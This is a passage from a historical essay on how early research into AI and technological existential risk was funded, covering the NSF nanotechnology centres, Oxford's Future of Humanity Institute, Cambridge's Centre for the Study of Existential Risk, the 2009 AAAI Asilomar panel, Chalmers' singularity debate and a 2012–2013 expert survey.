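Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had campaigned for the national nanotechnology programme. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men, published two days before Bush signed the act. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat and too sticky for the job. Drexler replied that his machines, which had no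 such fingers, would bring whole molecules together in the right position and let them react, as enzymes do.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that known enzymes work in water, and that a machine that depended on water could not make steel or silicon. Drexler answered that he had meant a factory with conveyors and computers, and no enzymes. Smalley thought this did not address the chemistry. He expected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, with very few useful exceptions.

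The two men also disagreed about whether to discuss the danger. Smalley believed speculation about it threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash. He was not asking the government to take his warning on trust, because he asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review that might have shown Drexler's proposals were wrong.

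An earlier version of the nanotechnology bill in Congress called for a study of whether Drexler's "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, something chemists had already achieved. According to a commentary in The New Atlantis that is sympathetic to Drexler, the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies, was to blame for the change. The commentary reports that an Alliance official admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed, though the Alliance's president mocked the idea of a plot. Lobbying is therefore a likely cause of the change, but senators may have had other reasons for agreeing to it.

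The government may have had reasons to exclude Drexler besides his warning of catastrophe. He also wanted it to pay for a large engineering project to build his machines, and he told Smalley that failing to do so would amount to unilateral disarmament. A sceptical official could have rejected the project without holding any view about the warning. The Singularity Institute's plan to build its own machine created the same difficulty. A proposal only to study the danger would have been easier to defend.

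Congress had asked the National Research Council about self-replicating machines and AI. The preface to the council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), explains that its committee of 23 experts considered the more futuristic topics, including the use of nanotechnology in developing AI, but decided that assessing them would be "premature and speculative at best". The committee chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", mainly to health and the environment. Most of its members came from science, engineering and industry, though it also included a pastor and a member of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

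The committee's reasoning was understandable. Congress wanted to know whether nanotechnology needed standards and guidelines, and it is difficult to write a safety standard for a machine nobody can describe. But the committee could have recommended research on the question without proposing a standard. An AI risk advocate who needed a similar panel's approval in 2006 would probably have received the same answer.

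### Who received the money

The main grants went to universities. In October 2005 the NSF announced a network for research on nanotechnology and society, with centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006) gives the total as $14.3 million over five years. The NSF later renewed both centres for another five years. It awarded $6.5 million to Arizona State (ASU News, *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*) and almost $6.1 million to Santa Barbara (Gallessich 2010, *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant to Fund Center for Nanotechnology*).

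| Recipient | First grant | Renewal | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University | $6.2 million | $6.5 million | Privacy, security, economic equality, human identity, policy |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | $5 million | About $6.1 million | History of the technology, public views of risk, technical development |
| Harvard University | $1.7 million | Not known | Database of researchers, patents and organisations |
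| University of South Carolina | $1.4 million | Not known | Images of nanotechnology, changes in scientific practice |

These were large sums by the standards of AI risk. Arizona State's first grant came to about $1.2 million a year, more than the Singularity Institute raised in contributions in any year before 2013. Harvard received slightly more for its database than the institute ever received from the Thiel Foundation. But the grants were small compared with the rest of the nanotechnology programme. The whole network cost less than $3 million a year, while federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on nanotechnology in 2005. Sherman's 5 per cent of that would have been about $55 million.

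The topics announced for the four universities did not include AI beyond human control, though Arizona State's came closest. In *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005), the university's centre said it would study how rapid technological change might affect democracy and privacy and even alter human identity. David Guston, the political scientist who led the centre, talked about paint containing invisible sensors that could record everything in a room, and about a brain implant the size of a sugar cube that would hold the contents of the Library of Congress. He thought that merging the human and the non-human raised profound questions.

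Guston's examples suggest that the NSF would fund research on technology that did not yet exist. A brain implant containing a national library was speculative in 2006, and the government was paying Guston to think about such things. But he was interested in what people might do with new devices and what the devices might do to them. None of his examples involved people dying or losing control of their machines.

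Foresight was not among the four recipients. It is unclear whether it applied, alone or with a university, so its absence doesn't show that the NSF rejected it. Foresight's president testified alongside three other experts when Congress discussed the dangers of nanotechnology, but the money to study those dangers went to political scientists, historians and other academics who had not made Foresight's warnings their central claim.

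### Starting from nearer problems

An optimist can point out that public money appeared quickly. In 2001 the NSF funded no research on nanotechnology and society, but by the end of 2005 it was funding two centres and two other projects. Its officials were looking for researchers and could cite a law that named AI exceeding human capacity as an appropriate concern. A philosopher or political scientist at a university could have applied to study how nanotechnology would affect privacy and employment, and included a project on whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

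A pessimist would answer that reviewers might have accepted the first part of this proposal and cut the second. The National Research Council did much the same to its instructions from Congress, and Colvin had urged lawmakers to spend the research money on near-term work. Researchers who depended on renewals every five years might also have gradually stopped mentioning extinction, the advocates' central claim, without being told to, as they noticed which topics reviewers liked.

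The pessimist is probably right about panels of physical scientists, but those panels did not control all the money. From 2003 the NSF was bringing its social scientists into decisions on nanotechnology, and Guston's success suggests that reviewers accepted speculation when it came from a respectable department and served a wider question. An agency could also refuse an official study of a topic more easily than it could forbid a professor with a five-year grant to write about it. Advocates would therefore most likely have had to spend most of their time on nearer problems and present extinction as one possible outcome among several. This would have frustrated them, but they would not have had to give up the claim. This judgement rests on how reviewers treated similar subjects, because no American agency is known to have received an application to study human extinction from AI in these years.

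The Singularity Institute lacked the credentials to win such a grant in 2005. By 2009 it would have been a more plausible junior partner, and it could easily have known about the programme through Kurzweil, who had testified on the bill. This kind of funding was open much earlier to academics with university posts, if they were willing to work on nanotechnology too.

Public money would also have given the advocates different colleagues. At the 2003 hearing, Winner objected to leaving decisions about nanotechnology to scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. He wanted panels of ordinary citizens to examine the technology early, and he thought the government should begin with the country's greatest needs instead of looking for uses for powerful new tools. AI ethics researchers now make similar complaints about AI companies. Advocates at a centre like Guston's would regularly have had to answer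 such objections from colleagues funded by the same agency, starting in about 2005, fifteen years before the open quarrel began.

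## University institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, 2005–2016

In October 2005, as the NSF announced its two centres for nanotechnology and society, Nick Bostrom was setting up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its researchers could write openly about human extinction, and they studied existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. The institute had the university posts and steady output of journal articles that the Singularity Institute lacked. If missing credentials were the main obstacle to public funding for AI risk research, the Oxford institute should have found such funding much easier to raise.

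### Who paid for the Oxford institute

Bostrom hoped to reach the philanthropist James Martin through the university's development office. Martin had been a computing entrepreneur before he became a futurist. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. According to institute legend, the university had seated Bostrom next to him at a dinner for donors. A small part of the gift funded Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years.

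Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report of a researcher who had joined in January 2006, divides the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 like this:

| Source | Period | Sum | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | 60% (both School grants) |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | |
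| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | 20% |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | 20% |

One donor also gave £225,000 to supplement the second School grant, though the £760,000 may already include this gift. The total is between £4.1 million and £4.4 million, or less than £400,000 a year. The sums are consistent with Sandberg's rounded percentages.

Like Thiel and Tallinn, Martin was a technology patron, so most of the institute's money came from a computing fortune. But it came through a university school with its own aims, and the School's director, Ian Goldin, expected researchers to explain how their work could change policy. Martin also may not have given all of the £2.5 million. In March 2009 he pledged $50 million to match new donations to the School, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010),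 so other donors may have paid for part of the second grant.

In April 2014 Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at the institute, took notes on a call with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute day to day. The notes, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), put the annual budget at about £700,000, enough for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. More than 80 per cent came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects. These were almost certainly Amlin's project and the School's programme on future technology, so the academic funder was itself endowed by a rich individual, Martin.

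Amlin's money is the only large item in the breakdown that clearly did not come from technology wealth. Alexander Tamas, a private donor, funded a fellowship for Daniel Dewey, one of two technical AI safety researchers the institute hired in 2011 and 2012.

Oxford seems to have spent little or nothing on the institute's researchers. For each one, the institute paid the university an £8,000 infrastructure charge as well as office rent. Oxford did provide a respected affiliation and an introduction to the most important donor, which helped a small research group a great deal. But the institute does not prove that universities would pay for work on extinction, because a donor paid Oxford to house it.

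### The ENHANCE project

Sandberg's breakdown contains no public money, but he also writes that the institute's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Miah (2006), in *Enhance Project*, noted the launch of the project's website that March and described a very large network with money from the Sixth Framework Programme, the EU's main research budget at the time. A blog post, *EU Enhance Project* (2006), gives the objectives from the website, which match those in an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

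In 2004, European officials invited proposals on the ethics of improving the minds and bodies of healthy people. The applicants proposed to study ways to make people think better, feel happier, live longer or perform better at sport. A group in Bristol coordinated the work, and Oxford took on the part about thinking. The call for proposals also covered combining human and artificial material, so the EU, like the NSF, was willing to pay philosophers to consider fairly exotic futures.

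It is unclear how much of the money went to Oxford, or why Sandberg's breakdown leaves it out. The institute shared the work with a neighbouring Oxford centre for practical ethics, which may have received the grant. Sandberg also leaves out two awards from 2015, a €2 million European research grant and $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, so he probably counted gifts and contracts but not competitive grants. If so, his figures understate the public share of the institute's income, but calculating by how much would require the university's accounts.

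Through ENHANCE, European taxpayers were in effect helping to support an institute concerned with human extinction as early as 2006, although the project itself was not about extinction. Sandberg recalls that the researchers set out to produce the "deliverables" the EU wanted while creating "a protected space" for the questions that really interested them.

In return, the institute focused heavily on the ethics of human enhancement for several years. It wound this work down from about 2010, when its researchers concluded that enhancement would probably matter much less over the coming years than global catastrophes or AI. Money was only part of the reason for the work. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, and would probably have written about enhancement anyway. The EU happened to be offering money for this interest of theirs, but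 had no comparable call for research on extinction.

### What the academic route cost

Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute ever started. He writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a place in a single discipline, and the institute began with none of these. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

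Researchers at Bostrom's institute felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the small group and its associates produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg admits that they may have done a fair amount of this research to satisfy grants. They sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so Bostrom also had to choose recruits whose work they could understand.

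To illustrate the problem, Sandberg quotes an unnamed commenter on LessWrong. The commenter was Bostrom, probably writing in 2011, since the discussion also mentions a conference that the institute first held that January. He explained that without enough private donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and so do some work less relevant to the problems he wanted to solve. He worried that private donors would then hold this work against the institute. Another participant thought it was hard to get academics to change their research agendas, and guessed that the institute had to hire two or three people to gain one who contributed as much to the study of existential risk as Sandberg or his colleague Toby Ord.

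Bostrom was talking to possible donors, so he had a reason to stress the value of unrestricted gifts. The same is true of Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2014, when he told Beckstead that Bostrom and Dewey could spend almost all their time on what they considered most important, while their colleagues could largely do so but worked under "fairly substantial constraints" from funders. However, Sandberg described the same constraints after the institute had closed and no longer needed to raise money, so they were probably real. By 2014 they seem to have been tolerable.

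The work for Amlin was one such compromise. Insurers rely on a few shared mathematical models to estimate their losses from catastrophes. If a model is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake at once, much as banks did before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Amlin paid the institute to study this danger, and by 2015 the partners had devised a system for scoring it. The research was useful and somewhat related to catastrophic risk, but Sandberg calls it "not a natural fit", and the institute later passed it on to economists at Oxford.

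A donation could also buy more research than a public grant of the same size. A researcher cost the institute about £55,000 a year in salary, pension, rent and other essentials, or £77,000 with travel, conferences and support staff. Oxford required the institute to charge the full economic cost, which was considerably higher, for anyone on a research council grant, but usually waived this rule for posts that donors paid for.

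Grant applications also took time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom recalls suggesting to an official at a funding agency that shorter forms might lead to equally good decisions. The official replied that agencies use long forms so that they can point to a rigorous process if they are criticized. An official who worries about criticism will also be wary of speculative research, however good it is, whereas a donor like Martin did not have to justify decisions to anyone.

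None of these funders is on record as asking the institute to stop writing about extinction. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published "Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?" in *Nature*. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's conference on the subject that year. To keep their academic home, the advocates at Oxford gave up time, did paperwork and took on some topics they did not want, but they kept their central claim. Yudkowsky would have found such a home much harder to get. Sandberg complains that the university made it practically impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background.

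### Open Philanthropy's grants and the closure at Oxford

The institute eventually got the unrestricted money that Bostrom had wanted. Donations rose after his book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017, and the institute planned to put £1 million of it into reserves and to hire more staff (Open Philanthropy, 2017). *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (Oxford Martin School, October 2018) announced a gift of up to £13.3 million, £6 million of it up front, from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Beckstead, who had worked at the institute, was by then at Open Philanthropy and investigated the grant (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute*).

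The institute now relied on the Facebook fortune that also supported MIRI. It grew to about 40 people and no longer had to study insurance, but much of the second grant remained unspent. Sandberg blames the philosophy faculty, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. He describes the institute's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted the emails it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it, and found 308. Ough reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic a donor offered to pay for an expanded forecasting project, but accepting the money would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the project needed outside software engineers.

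Others lay much of the blame on the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had left for Cambridge, wrote that during his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The institute irritated the university in small ways, for example by failing to cancel a guest's SIM card and leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, survived in the same faculty. Sandberg himself concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics.

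In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he wrote in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email played no part in the decision. In its public statement, the university gave no specific reason. It said that it "regularly consider[s] the best structures" for its research, and it recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field.

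The closure came ten years after the early advocates chose their funders, so it can't have influenced them. But it shows that a university can close an institute that has plenty of money, a danger MIRI never faced as an independent charity. Ough also found that the mismatch between institute and faculty grew as the institute attracted money with fewer obligations. Having to produce journal papers and work on recognisable topics had been a nuisance, but it had also given Bostrom's researchers something in common with the faculty's philosophers. Once they had money from a technology fortune and no longer had to meet those demands, they had less reason to please the faculty. Even so, the institute, which began with a three-year grant, lasted 19 years.

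### Cambridge asks the research councils

The Oxford institute had won public money mostly for other subjects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge applied for public money to study existential risk itself, so it is a better test of whether governments would fund research on extinction. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn launched the centre in November 2012, before it had an office or long-term funding.

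At Cambridge, too, the first money came from a technology patron. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits Tallinn's donation with setting up the centre, but he gave only £60,000, about the cost of one researcher for a year. It covered travel, workshops, a website, some administrative help and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. The founders used the time it paid for to apply for grants.

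They first approached the European Research Council (ERC), which funds ambitious academic research for the EU. In January 2013 they and Bostrom's institute applied jointly for a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom were to lead it with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who worked on obligations to future generations. The centre's advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. By August, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, the bid had passed the first two rounds, and the applicants expected a final decision at the end of the year. If it succeeded, they thought they could hire a full research team the following spring.

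The ERC rejected the bid, though Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in April 2014 that it had been "nearly approved". According to the applicants, the reviewers ranked it very highly, but it was always unlikely to succeed because it asked for so much money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. The plan would have cost around £5 million and paid for a director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator at a centre that did not yet employ any full-time researchers.

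In the autumn of 2013 they also applied to the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), the main British public funder of philosophy and history. Again the application ranked highly but was not funded. By the following April another small application to the AHRC had reached the final round. It would have paid part of Sandberg's salary and half the cost of a postdoctoral researcher for a year. Its outcome is unclear.

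This account relies on what the applicants said about their own reviews, and they wanted supporters to stay hopeful. Most applications to these councils fail, including many that reviewers like, so a high ranking does not necessarily mean the bid came close to being funded. Still, the ERC advanced it through two rounds of competition. Its reviewers did not dismiss the whole subject in the first round, whereas the National Research Council's committee had dismissed self-replicating machines in 2006.

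According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the German government's scientific attaché made the first approach to the Cambridge centre in October 2013. They met to discuss existential risk the following September, which led to workshops on biotechnology and research into flu transmission. Price noticed that his European contacts were particularly interested in biological risks. It would have been hard to interest them in AI alone, but the centre covered several dangers, so officials who came to discuss flu would also meet people worried about AI.

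After the councils turned them down, the founders went to charitable foundations. In April 2014 they were preparing an application to a major foundation for £1.5 million and hoped for an answer in November. That application may have led to their first large grant, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which draws on the fortune of the investor John Templeton. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) dates the centre's grant funding to 2015 and reports that the centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later supported a larger project there, "A Science of Global Risk", and described the centre's earlier work on extreme technological risk as the pilot.

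By April 2014, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity endowed from the Lever soap fortune, had agreed to support the Oxford group's research on population ethics, which asks how to value the lives of people who may never exist. The grant funded Toby Ord, part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time, and one new researcher. The Trust then gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which began work in 2016, based at Cambridge with Oxford as a partner.

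Within about four years of the Cambridge launch, two foundations with no roots in the technology industry were funding research on existential risk or the future of AI. The Leverhulme grant alone was more than twice the Oxford institute's listed income for 2005 to 2016. Tallinn's £60,000 had helped his colleagues reach other funders, the opposite of what happened to the Pugwash scientists when the Ford Foundation saw Eaton paying for everything. But both large grants came after *Superintelligence*, when the subject was far better known, so they don't show that either foundation would have said yes in 2008.

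### How near public funding came before 2014

The two institutes' known attempts to win money from European or British public funders went as follows:

| Date | Funder | Project | Place of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | European Union | ENHANCE | None | Funded |
| January 2013 | ERC | A New Science of Existential Risk | Probably one danger among several | Failed after two successful rounds |
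| Autumn 2013 | AHRC | Not known | Not known | Highly ranked, not funded |
| By April 2014 | AHRC | Small joint project | Not known | In the final round, outcome not known |
| August 2015 | ERC | Decisions about catastrophic threats | Part of one of three case studies | €2 million |

The council that made the 2015 award had turned down the joint bid less than two years earlier. Bostrom applied in the council's 2014 competition with a project called UnPrEDICT, according to CORDIS. He wanted to improve on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a dangerous activity until science has settled how dangerous it is. He pointed out that the research needed to settle the question can itself be the danger, for example when scientists make a virus more infectious to study it. The principle also gives no guidance to people who are uncertain about ethical questions, such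 as how much they owe future generations.

Bostrom proposed to treat competing moral theories rather like voters and use voting theory to decide what to do when nobody knows which theory is right. He would then add ways to handle ignorance about the facts, and test the results on geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and automation and machine intelligence. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) quotes him as saying that such technologies could have "catastrophic impacts on human civilization or the biosphere".

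That is very close to the advocates' central claim. The project summary does not use the words "extinction" or "existential risk", but the Future of Humanity Institute told its own readers that the grant would let Bostrom's team continue its work on existential risk. Bostrom had needed to present AI as one example of a general problem in decision-making, a small concession similar to the one a researcher on nanotechnology and society would have had to make in the United States.

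The design of UnPrEDICT may explain why the ERC accepted it after rejecting the earlier joint bid. It was cheaper, had a single leader and used established tools of philosophy and decision theory, while under the joint bid, the council would have helped create a new science. But Bostrom was also better known by 2015, and the discussion of his book may have made reviewers more comfortable with the subject. He entered the competition in the year the book appeared, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. If the design mattered more than his reputation, he could have won a similar grant several years earlier.

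Bostrom could have applied to the European Research Council for money to study extinction or AI. The council opened in 2007, when he already had a post at Oxford and a list of publications, but no application to it on either subject before 2013 is on record. He had good reason to prefer safer applications on enhancement, since he had three researchers to support in those years and a School grant that kept them employed. Long forms and low odds would also have discouraged anyone in his position. Still, the lack of public funding for AI risk before 2013 is not evidence that public funders had refused to pay for it.

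Some of the joint bid's difficulty came from its size and its lack of a home discipline, so the 2013 rejections were not necessarily about extinction. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ideas into Action*, the School's founding director writes that funding councils had long struggled to support interdisciplinary research of any kind. Economists and engineers with an unfamiliar plan for studying cities might also have been rejected.

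Before 2014, public funders had paid for related work at Oxford and had seriously considered paying for research on existential risk, but no grant specifically for AI risk is on record at either institute. From about 2009, a smaller project on decisions about catastrophe, with AI as one case, would probably have had a fair chance of public funding, roughly the same as any other unusual humanities proposal. It could have supported two or three researchers, but it would not have replaced Martin's money at Oxford. It would have helped the Singularity Institute only if a university had taken on some of the institute's staff.

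It would also have paid for philosophy more readily than for technical work on making AI safe. Two philosophers, an astronomer and an economist led the bid that came closest in 2013. None of them was an AI researcher, and a proposal for technical work would have needed the approval of reviewers who were AI researchers.

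## What AI researchers made of the warning, 2008–2014

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, set up a panel of some of the most prominent AI researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to consider the advocates' claim that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and cited I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent successors. The subject had therefore reached the leaders of the profession within eight years of the Singularity Institute's founding, though they could have learned of it from Good, Kurzweil or science fiction instead.

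### The panel at Asilomar

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Counting the two chairs, it had 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. None were from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

The members split into groups on loss of control, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics, and talked by email and telephone for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. The biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on some of their own research, but the AI researchers felt no such urgency because many of them found their field's progress disappointing.

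That August, the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described the panel as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. It gave no reasons. The members still agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, so that fewer of them did unexpected things. Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, distinguish its possible forms, and work out how likely and how dangerous each one was. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute were already working on similar questions.

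The group on loss of control also proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and shifting attention to nearer problems that people could act on. Both an applicant for a grant to research AI risk and a hostile reviewer could have quoted the report to support their case.

The group's leader, David McAllester, was much less sceptical than the report. He told the blogger who wrote *The Singularity* (2009) that computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Yet the blogger thought the newspaper coverage of the panel read like bad science fiction. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) had put the subject on the front page, and Horvitz had told the paper that "technologists are replacing religion".

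In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. The warnings came from outside the field, and researchers in the field found them too alarmist. This suggests that they resisted the warnings partly because of who gave them, though they might have reacted the same way to a colleague who predicted catastrophe.

It is unclear whether the early advocates tried to influence the panel, though they could have written to the email address AAAI gave for comments. In July 2009 six members presented the findings in an open conference session. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) listed it as an hour in a ballroom in Pasadena. At least one of the advocates' supporters came across the interim report only later and wondered how the community had missed it. If the institute's staff missed it too, they lost a good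 opportunity, because the profession's leaders had just recommended some of the research the staff wanted to do.

The panel had little effect for several years. Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished their findings in an academic book, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and AAAI's page on the panel has no later report. Early in 2014, however, Horvitz proposed a hundred-year programme of studies to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control over AI among the programme's possible topics and asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. He thought studies could either show that such fears were groundless or suggest ways to make the danger less likely.

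### Chalmers and his critics

Philosophers could take up the subject by publishing arguments, without first raising money for a laboratory. Nick Bostrom had already argued in the journal *Futures* that machines might outsmart humans within 50 years. Five commentators responded, and Bostrom reports in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that one of them, Ellen Jenkins, agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention.

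The best-known academic treatment before 2014 came from David Chalmers, a philosopher already famous for his work on consciousness. He had been interested in the intelligence explosion since he was a graduate student in the early 1990s, but an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to work on it seriously. The Summit's organisers had therefore reached at least one influential academic. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called it a shame that philosophers and AI researchers had mostly ignored the idea, and suggested that its "highly speculative flavour" had put them off.

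Chalmers argued that people would build AI as intelligent as a human, probably within centuries, and that within decades of that, someone would extend the same methods to make a machine more intelligent than any human. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow, and within further decades machines would be as far above humans as humans are above mice. He allowed that a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop could interrupt the process. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. He listed human extinction among the possible results.

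In 2010, Awret and Chalmers planned a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and they received enough commentaries to fill two issues (Awret 2012, *Introduction*). In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted 26 commentaries. He judged that about four wholeheartedly endorsed the idea that an intelligence explosion was likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. Of the eight contributors he classed as AI researchers, six were supportive or sympathetic. However, they included Ray Kurzweil and others already known to be interested in the subject, so they aren't representative of the profession. Shulman and Bostrom also contributed an article.

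Drew McDermott, one of the two sceptical AI researchers, objected that improvements might keep getting smaller. If each new machine adds half as much intelligence as the previous one, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. Chalmers replied that he had assumed a minimum size for each step. That answers the formal objection, but Chalmers conceded that a critic could still doubt that steps of that size would continue. Igor Aleksander, the other sceptic, thought people would have to understand their own minds completely before they could design a better one. Chalmers answered that engineers might copy a brain or let AI evolve without fully understanding the result.

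According to Chalmers, four of the seven thorough sceptics did not really engage with his arguments. McDermott did, but he also thought that people should worry about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment. A hundred researchers would have been several times the combined staff of the Oxford and Berkeley institutes, so by this standard far too few people were working on AI risk. But a commentator who agreed with Chalmers only had to write an article, while a funding agency would have had to take money away from other research.

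### The survey of 2012–2013

The first large attempt to find out what AI researchers thought about the danger came from the advocates' side. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited 549 people in four groups to fill in a short online questionnaire. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Vincent Müller or both authors had helped to organise, including two at Oxford in December 2012. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

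The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of existing. Assuming it would exist at some point, they then estimated the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. They also divided 100 per cent among five long-term outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

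| Group | Replies | Even chance by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years (median) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI, Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
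| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The overall 18 per cent figure for existential catastrophe depends heavily on participants in the Oxford conferences, who supplied more than two-fifths of the replies and were unusually committed to the idea of general AI. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly did ordinary technical work, gave an average of about 7 per cent. The most-cited authors also gave a 60 per cent chance to good or extremely good outcomes.

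People who found the questions silly may not have answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. All three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the average for their group, but three answers are too few to show whether the rest agreed with Dreyfus.

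Even with these doubts, the results make it hard to believe that the whole profession considered the claim nonsense. An 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe would be very high for any other technology. The respondents may not have thought hard about a number they chose from a list, and nobody asked whether they would fund research on the danger or let a student work on it. But an advocate looking for a technical collaborator would probably have found some candidates among the 29 well-known authors who replied.

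### Krueger and Russell

David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning, came to the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013 because he was worried about extinction. He wanted to study deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, with the people who knew it best. In *Diary of a Doomer*, written more than a decade later, he recalls that most of them had not really thought about the danger. Over drinks, a fellow student asked him what would happen after people built superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

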